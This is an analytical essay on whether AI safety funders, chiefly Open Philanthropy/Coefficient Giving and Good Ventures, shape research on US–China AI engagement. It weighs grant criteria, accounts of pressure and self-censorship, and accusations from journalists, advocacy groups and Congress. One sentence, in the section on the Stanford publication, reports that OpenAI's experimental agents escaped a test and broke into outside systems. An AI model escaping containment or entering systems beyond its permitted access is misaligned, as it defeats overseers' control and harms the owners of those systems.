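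Luke Muehlhauser, who led this grantmaking, has since counted export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment among the measures that, in his personal view, have arguably made concrete progress against the worst risks from AI. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he chose grantees for their opposition to hawkish policy. It does not rule out a preference for engagement, since someone can favour both controls and dialogue.

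### How the calls for proposals selected work

By 2024 cooperation between states had become an explicit aim in one of the six subject areas of an open call for proposals on AI governance. The version of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* that closed in January 2026 invited work on international governance, including efforts "to improve coordination and cooperation among key state actors". The call does not name China, although China is plainly one of those actors. The other five areas were technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, law, and analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

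Several of these areas, including the governance of computing power and the protection of models from theft, suit hawkish work at least as well as engagement. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, listed seven papers as examples of research it might fund. Two were about chips, including one on national competitiveness in the semiconductor supply chain, and none was about dialogue with another country.

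Applicants began with a short expression of interest, which the funder advised them to spend no more than an hour on. Staff judged it mainly on whether the project had a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risk and on the applicant's record and strategic judgement. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, which a staff member investigated, also considering its risks, cost and scale.

Someone sceptical of China could have met these criteria. Coefficient Giving welcomed projects that examined the evidence for an important claim, or argued that a proposed policy was unworkable or unwise. A study arguing that Chinese officials do not mean what they say about AI safety would fit, because a government that trusted them might leave itself exposed. A study of Chinese censorship software would probably not fit, however good it was. These criteria set an agenda, but the funder announced them in advance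 and applied them to every subject.

Intellectual background was a less obvious filter. Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with its general outlook on AI would probably improve their chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. The Open Philanthropy version of the guidance suggested eleven readings, including *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. A specialist in Chinese politics unfamiliar with this literature would have started at a disadvantage, regardless of their views on the Chinese government.

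That filter, which selects for concern about catastrophe, could tilt China research even if no one at the foundation had a view on China. People who believe that an AI accident in any country could kill everyone have more reason to want Chinese and American scientists to talk than people who think the main danger is Chinese military power. If the first group is also more hopeful about cooperation on average, the filter selects for hope too. Whether that group is more hopeful is an empirical question, and Muehlhauser's praise for export controls is a reminder that the link between concern and hope is loose.

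The terms of the grants may matter too. First grants usually ran for one or two years, at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and the funder then considered renewal, so an analyst on such a grant would soon face another application. The bar was higher for general support, for which Coefficient Giving expected an organisation's plans to resemble its past successes. A group known for running dialogues would presumably find it easier to get unrestricted money for more of them than for a programme questioning whether dialogues work.

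Most applicants rejected at the first stage received no explanation. This is understandable, since by October 2024 applications had overwhelmed the staff and the funder had raised its standards to cope. But a rejected sceptic had no way to find out whether the problem was their view, the budget or the writing, and that leaves room for rumours about what a funder secretly wants.

When Coefficient Giving closed the call, it said it would put more staff time into finding and filling gaps itself. This gives its own judgement more influence over the agenda. It also makes any selection effect harder to detect, because an open call leaves a record of rejected applications, while nobody has a list of the people staff considered but didn't approach.

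### Missions of the recipients

The organisations that do engagement work say more directly that they want cooperation. The Safe AI Forum says its mission is to drive "global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks" and spreads the benefits of AI to everyone. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), which announced that the forum had become an independent non-profit, describes its work as advancing international cooperation on extreme risk.

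Neither statement names China, but China appears in *Safe AI Forum*, a page published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Open Philanthropy has also supported. The page describes a research stream whose possible topics include crisis communication channels and "practical areas for China-West coordination". It lists the stream's mentor, Yawen Duan, as a senior researcher at both Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum, so some newcomers learn the subject from a person who belongs to two of the field's main organisations.

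The Packard Foundation, the conventional donor in this field, described its purpose more openly than Good Ventures, the safety-oriented one. Packard wrote that its 2026 grant would bring leading scientists together "to collaborate on mitigating risks from AI", while Good Ventures recorded only support for the Safe AI Forum's "work on AI policy".

Kwan Yee Ng's job at Concordia AI includes both promoting international cooperation on AI safety and publishing research on AI safety in China, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) reproduces the summary of a roughly 160-page report, in which Concordia gave a neutral-sounding purpose for the research, saying it wanted to close a gap in international understanding of Chinese thinking and action on AI safety.

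Concordia also tries to change what it describes. It has translated writing on AI alignment into Chinese and organised what one of its analysts called the first lecture series on the subject in China, with mostly Western speakers. When it reports growing Chinese interest in AI safety, it is partly reporting the results of its own work. Such reports can still be accurate, but a careful reader would want to know how Concordia measured that interest.

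A funder does not need to ask grantees to promote US–China cooperation if that is already their purpose. Changing funders would not remove the difficulty. If an employee of the Safe AI Forum concluded that dialogues with China achieve nothing, they would be arguing against the Forum's main activity, whether Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn or the Packard Foundation paid their salary.

### The funder's case for more donors

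Open Philanthropy has itself argued that its dominance is a problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), it acknowledged that philanthropic funding for AI safety was concentrated in Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and said other donors could correct the two funders' blind spots. As an example of its own error, it admitted that it had been slow to see the rising value of technical safety research and was now catching up.

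The argument for having diverse funders was strongest for policy work. A donation to a medical charity buys the same medicine whoever the donor is, but people judge a policy group partly by its backers. Right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. Many of the foundation's leading grantees therefore wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

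Such a limit makes other people's donations more valuable. If a group accepts at most half its income from Good Ventures, each dollar from elsewhere allows it to take one more dollar from Good Ventures. With a limit of 40%, it could take 67 cents more. Open Philanthropy said that, partly for this reason, it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. IAPS gets 95% of its recorded money from one funder, far above a limit of 40% or 50%.

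This argument is mainly about reputation and influence. A think tank that recommends talks with Beijing has a harder time in Congress if opponents can trace its budget to a single donor known for worrying about AI catastrophe, even if the donor never looked at the draft. Open Philanthropy did not say that dependence on its money had changed anyone's findings.

The article also appealed to donors able to give at least $250,000 a year, and the foundation offered them tailored lists of grants. A new donor who follows such a list makes a grantee look more independent, and may make the grantee feel safer, but has little effect on selection, because the same staff have chosen the work. The foundation did refer donors to two other advisers that work independently of it, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. It also said that it advised over 20 donors, and earlier that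 those donors, taken together, turned down most of its recommendations, so they evidently exercise some judgement of their own.

By 2026 the most likely new donors were people who had become rich from AI companies. TNW, a technology news site, reported an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. It commented that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of AI companies. These donors would also be financially linked, since a fall in AI share prices would hurt most of them at once.

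### What Good Ventures would not fund

Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Good Ventures decided whether to fund them. For years, Good Ventures approved nearly all of them. In 2024 it announced that it would leave several smaller areas, worth less than 5% of its annual giving, and would not by default expand into new ones in the near term. After that, Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer assume that Good Ventures would fund a grant they recommended.

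Muehlhauser described the situation as he saw it around the end of 2024, in response to what he considered misconceptions. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, and that most guesses about why were wrong. Often it thought the work was good but that someone else should fund it. For example, some policy organisations outside the United States were better off with local funders, and some groups wanted donors without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies and other grantees. He said his colleagues had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors over the past year, including to organisations that Good Ventures had dropped.

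Muehlhauser did not mention China, but his remark about foreign policy groups is relevant to it. A Beijing organisation that advises Chinese regulators would have obvious reasons to avoid an American foundation's money, as would a British group that wanted to look neutral between the US and China. The lack of a grant to such a group would therefore be weak evidence of what the foundation thought of its work.

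Muehlhauser wrote in his first post that he regularly recommended right-of-centre policy work to "several funders". When a reader asked whether the omission of Good Ventures from that sentence meant anything, he confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He called the boundaries fuzzy and said they fell far short of a ban on anything slightly right of centre. Open Philanthropy itself acknowledged the limit the following October, writing that some conservative groups might not suit Good Ventures.

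Muehlhauser also argued that the limit did little damage. He said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for conservative work on AI risk, but his team had found few projects good enough to support after years of looking. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that builds websites and venues for people working on AI risk, did not believe this. He thought Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could do such work. He also estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team, and Habryka conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance, where he knew less.

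A limit on conservative advocacy is different from a limit on hawkish research about China. Export controls have had support from both American parties, and the defence think tanks that Open Philanthropy funds include analysts who favour them. But some of the people most hostile to dialogue with Beijing work at conservative institutions. If Good Ventures turned down such an institution because of its politics, the funded research on China would include less scepticism about dialogue, even though nobody had objected to the institution's views on China. There is no identified case of this in the public statements.

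### Accounts of pressure

Habryka made a stronger allegation in a 2024 online comment, writing that Open Philanthropy would never tell grantees to avoid controversy or embarrassing associations, since a direct instruction could cause a scandal. He said grantees who did not infer that they should avoid them would receive less and less money, or none. By his account, grantees were safe if they said nothing strange in public, had "good judgement" about communications and did nothing to strain Moskovitz's relationships with others.

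He expanded on this in a podcast. According to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he mainly claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said projects then had to be obviously safe, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was "pretty one sided".

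Habryka knew the field well and had spoken at length with the foundation's staff, but he also had a grievance, since Lightcone was among the organisations he listed as no longer able to get the foundation's money. He described his comment as partly speculative but said he was confident about the broad trend. A list of groups that lost funding fits his explanation, but it would also fit a funder that had changed its priorities or thought the work had got worse. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know what the groups had said or done before the decision, and what happened to similar groups that had kept quiet.

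Another participant in that discussion was more relaxed than Habryka about playing politics but still thought the foundation had created an intellectual monoculture. This person described a habit of "checking in" with others before saying or doing anything, and claimed to have seen the foundation try to restrain people who wanted to explain AI risks to policymakers. They conceded that the foundation's concern about inexperienced messengers was real, and thought the blocking had become less severe.

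Carla Zoe Cremer's experience shows in more detail how fear of a funder can work. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that existing methods of studying threats to humanity's survival were not fit for purpose and might increase harm. Much of the field it criticised had ties to effective altruism, the movement from which Open Philanthropy grew, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

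When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that she and Luke Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the published text was version 28. Some reviewers engaged with it generously. Others, often senior scholars, told the pair privately that criticising central figures in the movement could stop them getting funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, some tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders.

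Cremer said at the outset that she did not know whether the fears were justified, and she did not accuse Open Philanthropy of threatening anyone. Later in the discussion she said that she had asked the worried scholars for their evidence and found it unconvincing, and that her own dealings with the foundation's staff suggested the opposite. She thought the foundation might behave well while people lower down, who controlled jobs and smaller budgets, acted as if it would behave badly.

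This kind of self-censorship requires no pressure from the funder, and a small perceived risk is enough to sustain it. If a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a critical paper will lose their group a $400,000 grant, the expected loss is $20,000, while the paper itself probably earns nothing. A senior colleague responsible for other people's salaries may advise against publishing even if they think the funder almost certainly wouldn't mind. A funder can lower that 5% only by giving people reason to think the risk is smaller, for instance by paying for criticism of itself.

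Other readers doubted Cremer's interpretation. Reviewers who call a paper weak may simply believe it is, and the authors had asked for their criticism. A colleague who dislikes a paper may also find it easier to warn about funders than to tell the author it is bad. Cremer kept the scholars' names private, so nobody else could ask them what they meant. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry about her experience and offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas.

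### Refusing the money

Some organisations deal with a funder's influence by avoiding its grants. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on how to make AI systems act as intended, received money from Open Philanthropy in 2022 but avoided its money for a time. Habryka said this was because of a conflict of interest involving the center's founder and a member of the foundation's staff. He said that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had also tried to avoid the foundation's money for similar reasons. Muehlhauser confirmed the earlier funding and said the foundation would support the Alignment Research Center again if the center had a use for the money.

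The case shows that a respected organisation could turn away from the largest funder and survive. But Habryka pointed out that much of the money available from other donors went to these two groups, which left less for organisations that had no choice about where to apply. The same could happen in China research, where the pool of alternative donors is much smaller. If the Safe AI Forum stopped taking Coefficient Giving's money, it would presumably ask Tallinn and Packard for more, and the Oxford China Policy Lab might then get less from Tallinn.

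### Grantees who criticise

Muehlhauser answered the charge that the foundation enforced conformity by saying that grantees often disagreed with his team and with one another. He wrote that the foundation had funded hundreds of people who rejected basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all, and that grantees sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. He also thought grantees criticized the leading AI companies too little in public.

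Some readers doubted that grantees criticised those companies much, so Muehlhauser posted about 30 examples that a colleague had collected. Most were social media posts by grantees and the foundation's staff. One was an essay on Anthropic's research, and two were documents that several grantees had worked on or signed. Six were posts by Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, which was then the Safe AI Forum's fiscal sponsor. After a reader questioned whether one of the writers was a grantee, the colleague checked again, and Muehlhauser said the list had wrongly included two writers from a publication the foundation had never funded.

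Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, meaning that his colleague gathered whatever examples were easy to find. It can show that at least some people who worked for grantees criticised AI companies, but not how many others held back. Such criticism was relevant because the foundation had personal and financial ties to some of the companies, notably Anthropic, but the companies were not paying these grantees. A list of grantees who had attacked Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures and then had their grants renewed would have addressed Habryka's argument more directly. He had already agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics, but thought Good Ventures was much less willing.

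### How much the testimony is worth

Current grantees and foundation staff are best placed to know about pressure, but they also have the most reason not to describe it. Grantees who complain may lose money, and those who say everything is fine have the same interest in keeping the funder happy. Staff know why they made each decision, but they have the foundation's reputation to protect. Former grantees and rejected applicants can speak more freely, but may be bitter. Cremer said that people had thanked her privately for writing what they would not dare to write, which suggests that the public record understates the worry about pressure, though it doesn't show that the worry was well founded.

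Statements that go against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Muehlhauser had nothing to gain from confirming that Good Ventures avoided some conservative advocacy. Cremer would have had a more dramatic story if she had blamed Open Philanthropy, but she said her own experience suggested otherwise. Together, these statements suggest that the main donor had political limits that applicants could not easily see, and that some researchers in a neighbouring field feared its disapproval without good evidence that it would punish them.

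None of these accounts concerns research on China. The nearest is Habryka's impression that FAR.AI was unhappy because Open Philanthropy kept pushing it to recruit and train new people when it wanted to do more of its own intellectual work. His account is second-hand and concerns FAR.AI's programme as a whole. The recorded grants do include large sums for events and field-building, which is consistent with his account, but they would look the same if FAR.AI had asked for the money.

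China specialists may be less exposed to pressure from funders than the people in these stories. Many have skills that universities, governments and companies will pay for, and a Carnegie scholar does not depend on effective altruists for friends or career prospects. But a specialist who works on both AI catastrophe and China has only a handful of possible funders. Scholars have interviewed nuclear weapons analysts about how donors affect what they write. Similar anonymous interviews with engagement researchers would be the obvious way to find out which description fits them better.

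## Published accusations and what they document

Journalists and political opponents can write about a funder more freely than its grantees can, and since 2023 several have investigated the money behind AI safety work. They had access to grant lists, tax filings and some private correspondence. Few of their accusations concern research on China. The most direct accusation about a safety funder and China policy is that the funder made Washington more hostile to Beijing.

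### Open Philanthropy's think tanks

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article alleged that Open Philanthropy had built a network of government fellows and think tanks that pushed policymakers to focus on AI catastrophe. Critics told Politico that this could draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They also thought a licensing system for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy, from smaller competitors.

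Some of the evidence was about staff. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists to work in government. By the time of the article, Horizon fellows worked for four senators prominent in AI legislation, and current and former fellows worked in the departments of defence, homeland security and state. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. This is evidence of a mild selection effect, but the fellowship was not about China.

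The grants to think tanks were much larger. The RAND Corporation received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funding.

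The most revealing record was an email that RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent on April 19, 2023, the month of the first RAND grant. It gave several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a proposal for licensing advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff, described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email. Its spokesman said the proposal was not yet final, RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis, and Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on its recommendations. Politico did not show that Alstott had changed his mind. It described him as a well-known effective altruist who had worked alongside Matheny in the Biden White House, so he may have favoured licensing long before the grant.

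Politico also documented ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies. Muehlhauser was then one of Anthropic's four board members, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment. Moskovitz said he would put any return on his own Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Many of the experts Politico consulted disputed this.

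That argument was about how Washington should regulate American companies, and none of the grants Politico described was for dialogue with China. For comparison with engagement research, CSET's $97 million is about 44 times the $2.2 million in recorded Open Philanthropy grants to the Safe AI Forum and Matt Sheehan's project at Carnegie. CSET studies many subjects besides China, but if only a twentieth of its money went to work on China, that would still be more than twice those grants.

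CSET is also central to the opposite charge. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in February 2024, accused effective altruists of using their White House access to promote a hawkish agenda. It said the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on semiconductor exports "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. Its evidence was that senior White House figures well placed to write the restrictions had belonged to CSET, where they had argued for using export rules to hold back Chinese AI.

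Politico's reporting supports part of this. Matheny, CSET's founding director, later oversaw technology and national security policy at the National Security Council before moving to RAND. A foundation could plausibly affect policy by funding a think tank whose staff then enter government, and Jacobin was right to examine this in connection with China. But an administration that already wanted chip controls would naturally have hired people who had argued for them. Open Philanthropy also made its first CSET grant years before the controls, and Jacobin doesn't show that the foundation asked for them or that any analyst held a different view before the funding.

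Comparing what CSET's staff wrote about export controls before and after they joined would be one way to test Jacobin's claim. If they already favoured controls, Open Philanthropy may have amplified their view without changing it. CSET told Politico that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. This answers a charge that Open Philanthropy told CSET what to conclude, but not a charge that it chose to fund people who already held the views it favoured.

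CSET is evidence against the claim that safety money makes research too friendly to China, and the dialogues raise a similar problem for Jacobin's critics of effective altruism. Muehlhauser later praised export controls, which suggests that the funder did not regret the policy, whatever role the funder played in it.

### Helping China by slowing America

Since 2025 many of the loudest accusations have come from the American right, usually on the grounds that China gains when the United States regulates its own companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, had accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to bring in rules for the whole country, and had warned that overregulation could cede the field to China. Erwin went further in *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, comparing effective altruists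 to people who wanted the West to give up its nuclear weapons. His evidence for the slogan "be nice to China" included a statement of principles about helping all of humanity, which does not amount to a position on the Chinese government.

The most ambitious attempt to trace the funding came in late April 2026 from Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. *The $43 Billion Machine* alleges that a small group of donors, together with Anthropic's founders, investors and staff, has created a $43 billion pipeline for left-of-centre causes and AI regulation. According to the report, the donors had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It attributes $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient Giving and puts political donations at more than $611 million, of which 99.8% went to Democrats.

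Accounts of these figures differ. By the group's figures, political donations are about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, but its press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* (Buzzetti), put the total at $6 billion and said that all of it had gone to support Democrats and left-wing causes. The press release also applied the 99.8% to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, whereas the summary applies it to the whole donor class. The New York Post described the $611 million as including money for AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's $3.9 billion covers all its grants, and the summary gives no separate figure for AI or for China.

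The summary mentions China in its closing lines, as the country to which America might "cede ground", and in a complaint that the non-profits oppose the administration's agenda for competing with it. The full report has a page on "the China connection", which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called "pretty weak". That is the opinion of a technology blogger who dislikes both sides and did not go through the page's evidence. The summary identifies no grant for research on China and no author who changed a conclusion.

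Buzzetti alleged in a press release that the organisations had blocked the hiring of Republicans and others who think differently. If true, this would be a selection effect that matters for engagement research, but the press release gives no example. Muehlhauser's admission that Good Ventures would not fund some conservative advocacy is better evidence for a narrower version of the same claim.

A student publication at Stanford tried a similar approach that October. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI development. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test and broken into outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*,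 an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

Wang traced these groups to safety donors through careers, donations and published lists of supporters. Page Hedley of Guidelight, for instance, opened an account on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang added that Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. That fund ended in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley took the job. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is among Encode's supporters.

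The ties are real, and some lead to funders that also pay for engagement research. But much of what Wang found was already public, because the letter acknowledged help from both non-profits and Encode lists its donors. The letter appeared a week after a widely reported incident, so it could have been a quick response or part of an earlier plan. Drafts from before July 21 would support the word "premeditated", but Wang relied on the order of events instead. The accusation concerns American legislation and public opinion, although a slowdown would raise the question of what China would do in the meantime.

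The published accusation that comes closest to addressing writing about China concerns journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticised the Tarbell Center, which uses money from donors including Open Philanthropy to place reporters in newsrooms. One fellow worked at the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong. The Examiner cited two of this fellow's stories, one about a Chinese company using AI to make its research more efficient and another, a few days later, about a study of chatbots' excessive flattery and its effects on mental health. The first was favourable to AI and the second was not. Neither assessed whether Beijing takes AI risks seriously, and two stories are far too few to show a pattern. The fellowship could well affect which subjects newspapers cover, since it pays for reporters who specialise in AI, but that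 would be influence on the press's agenda rather than on research.

### The Sanders panel and Singham's money

Senator Bernie Sanders brought four speakers to the US Capitol on April 29, 2026, to discuss AI as a threat to human existence. Two of the speakers, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, were Chinese. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue called the idea of a US–China AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate on safety.

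The panel was an unusually public form of engagement. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (May 2026) calls it the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. The report describes three sources of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, non-profits that receive money from Neville Roy Singham, and foundations belonging to foreign billionaires.

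Singham is an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai. The institute cites a Fox News review that found he put about $278 million into six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. The six include Tricontinental, a think tank that has argued against US chip controls since 2021. A 2023 New York Times investigation described his network as part of a global web of Chinese propaganda. The institute acknowledged that, as of May 2026, the US government had not charged any of the groups with failing to register as foreign agents or withdrawn any of their tax exemptions.

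Among the billionaires, the report focuses on Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss businessman whose two philanthropic organisations have given roughly $700 million to American non-profits, and the Oak Foundation, founded by the British billionaire Alan Parker. Oak gave more than $750 million to over 150 American groups in the decade to 2024. Nearly all the examples concern environmental and progressive organisations, several of which oppose new data centres.

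The money trail that the institute calls its cleanest begins with a $1,255,000 grant from the Wyss Foundation in 2024 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025, Americans for Financial Reform was one of more than 230 organisations that signed a letter demanding a national moratorium on new data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium bill 107 days after the letter. The institute treats this speed as a sign of coordination. But the grant came about a year before the letter, there is no sign that it was for work on data centres, and the letter would have had well over 200 signatories without this group. Advocacy organisations also lobby politicians to get bills introduced, so a bill that resembles their demands shows at most that the lobbying worked.

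None of this money is linked to the panel. The case against Zeng and Xue is that they have often appeared in Chinese state media. Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, had published Zeng on AI at least four times since 2023, and Xue had featured in China Daily and Global Times at least six times across 2024 and 2025. The institute also said that Xue had criticised chip controls on Chinese state television less than three months before the panel. That interview took place on February 20, 2025, more than 14 months before the panel. The error makes the interview and the panel look much more like parts of one campaign.

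The men's official ties still matter. A State Council counsellor is unlikely to tell American senators that Beijing's safety promises are empty, so listeners should discount his optimism. That would be equally true if no foundation existed. Dialogue organisers have the same problem with many Chinese participants.

The report does not mention Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or any other safety-oriented philanthropic funder. The institute accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate on safe AI, but it objects to foreign influence on American opinion in the meantime. Readers who remember only that the report linked AI safety to Chinese money could easily apply its accusations to the wrong donors.

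### How Congress took up the accusation

Several Republicans in Congress acted on these claims within weeks. On June 10 Tom Cotton, the Arkansas senator who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate what he described as a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party, that was trying to manipulate opinion on data centres (Cotton, 2026; Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). According to New Kerala's *US Senator Tom Cotton Demands Probe Into China-Linked AI Campaign* (2026), he pointed to Singham's network and to the two Chinese speakers on Sanders's panel.

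The Washington Free Beacon reported that Cotton and several other lawmakers, including Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for energy, had cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute's work. E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* reports that House Republicans also asked the FBI's director and the president's science advisers for a briefing by June 18 on the same subject, foreign campaigns against data centres.

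In July the House Ways and Means Committee announced subpoenas for Tricontinental, BreakThrough News and the People's Forum, all connected to Singham, after they had repeatedly failed to hand over documents (*Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits*, 2026). The committee had first asked for these records in 2025, well before the Bitcoin Policy Institute published its report. The committee's chairman, Jason Smith, told the Washington news site NOTUS that investigators had "tracked down Chinese money" in non-profits that organise protests against data centres (*Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*). He wanted the Treasury to end their tax exemptions.

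On September 23, Smith and John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the tax authorities. *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported their claim that Beijing was exploiting tax-exempt groups and social media. ICNL, a non-profit that tracks congressional investigations of civil society, says that the letter drew on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and OpenAI, and that it concerned groups including the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which Singham supports.

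OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts whose operators, apparently in support of the Chinese government's priorities, used ChatGPT to produce posts and images about ordinary people subsidising AI infrastructure. OpenAI is well placed to detect this because it can see what its users ask for. But it also needs data centres, so it has an interest in presenting opposition to them as foreign. The posts are evidence of a covert social media campaign, but not that China paid for the wider protests. They have no connection with researchers who study Chinese AI policy.

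Lawmakers used the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report in new letters about data centres, while the subpoenas continued an older inquiry into Singham's network. Neither the letters nor the subpoenas concerned the donors who fund engagement research. The subpoenas might produce bank records and correspondence, but nobody has obtained comparable material about the Safe AI Forum, IAPS or Sheehan's project.

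### Concordia AI at OpenAI

In November 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) relayed a Politico report about Concordia AI, an engagement organisation. A Concordia delegation had visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October to brief technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, and joined events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind had taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

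Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said the talks had covered Chinese research, safety concerns and possible international efforts to slow the development of more powerful systems. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

The coverage did not accuse Concordia of anything, and Maxwell's account does not mention who pays for Concordia's work. Asking would have been reasonable, because Concordia has acknowledged consulting fees from companies in mainland China. When Ng describes how seriously Chinese companies take safety, she may be describing clients. The organization's funding also matters to more people than it would in an ordinary briefing. An OpenAI researcher who believes that China would match a slowdown has a stronger reason to support one, and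 most such researchers cannot check the claim in Chinese sources.

Foundation money would raise a different concern. If a Western donor hoping for a joint slowdown had funded the trip, it would have been paying to present a hopeful source to the people whose support it needs. No record shows that this happened. A list of the trip's sponsors and of any Concordia clients among the companies discussed would settle both points.

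The timing makes the omission more surprising. Maxwell also reports that Moolenaar and another Republican, Andrew Garbarino, had begun to investigate American companies' use of Chinese AI. Moolenaar had signed the letter about Singham's network less than two months earlier. Nothing in Maxwell's account suggests that either man had raised the Beijing organisation that briefs American laboratories, though it would seem an obvious subject for a politician with both interests.

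### Who pays the accusers

Some of the most vocal critics of AI safety funding also have wealthy backers. The New York Post's article on the Bull Moose report quoted Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, as saying that "AI doomerism" would cause America to fall behind. Pixel Envy pointed out that the article did not explain who funds his group. Build American AI is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The committee's contributors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. *The Influence Machine* puts its contributions and commitments at more than $140 million.

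These donors have a clear interest in the argument because many of them own parts of AI companies that regulation could slow down, and fear of China is one of the more effective arguments against regulation. OpenAI told Wired that it has no corporate affiliation with either group and has "not provided funding or any other support to them", according to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his contribution personally.

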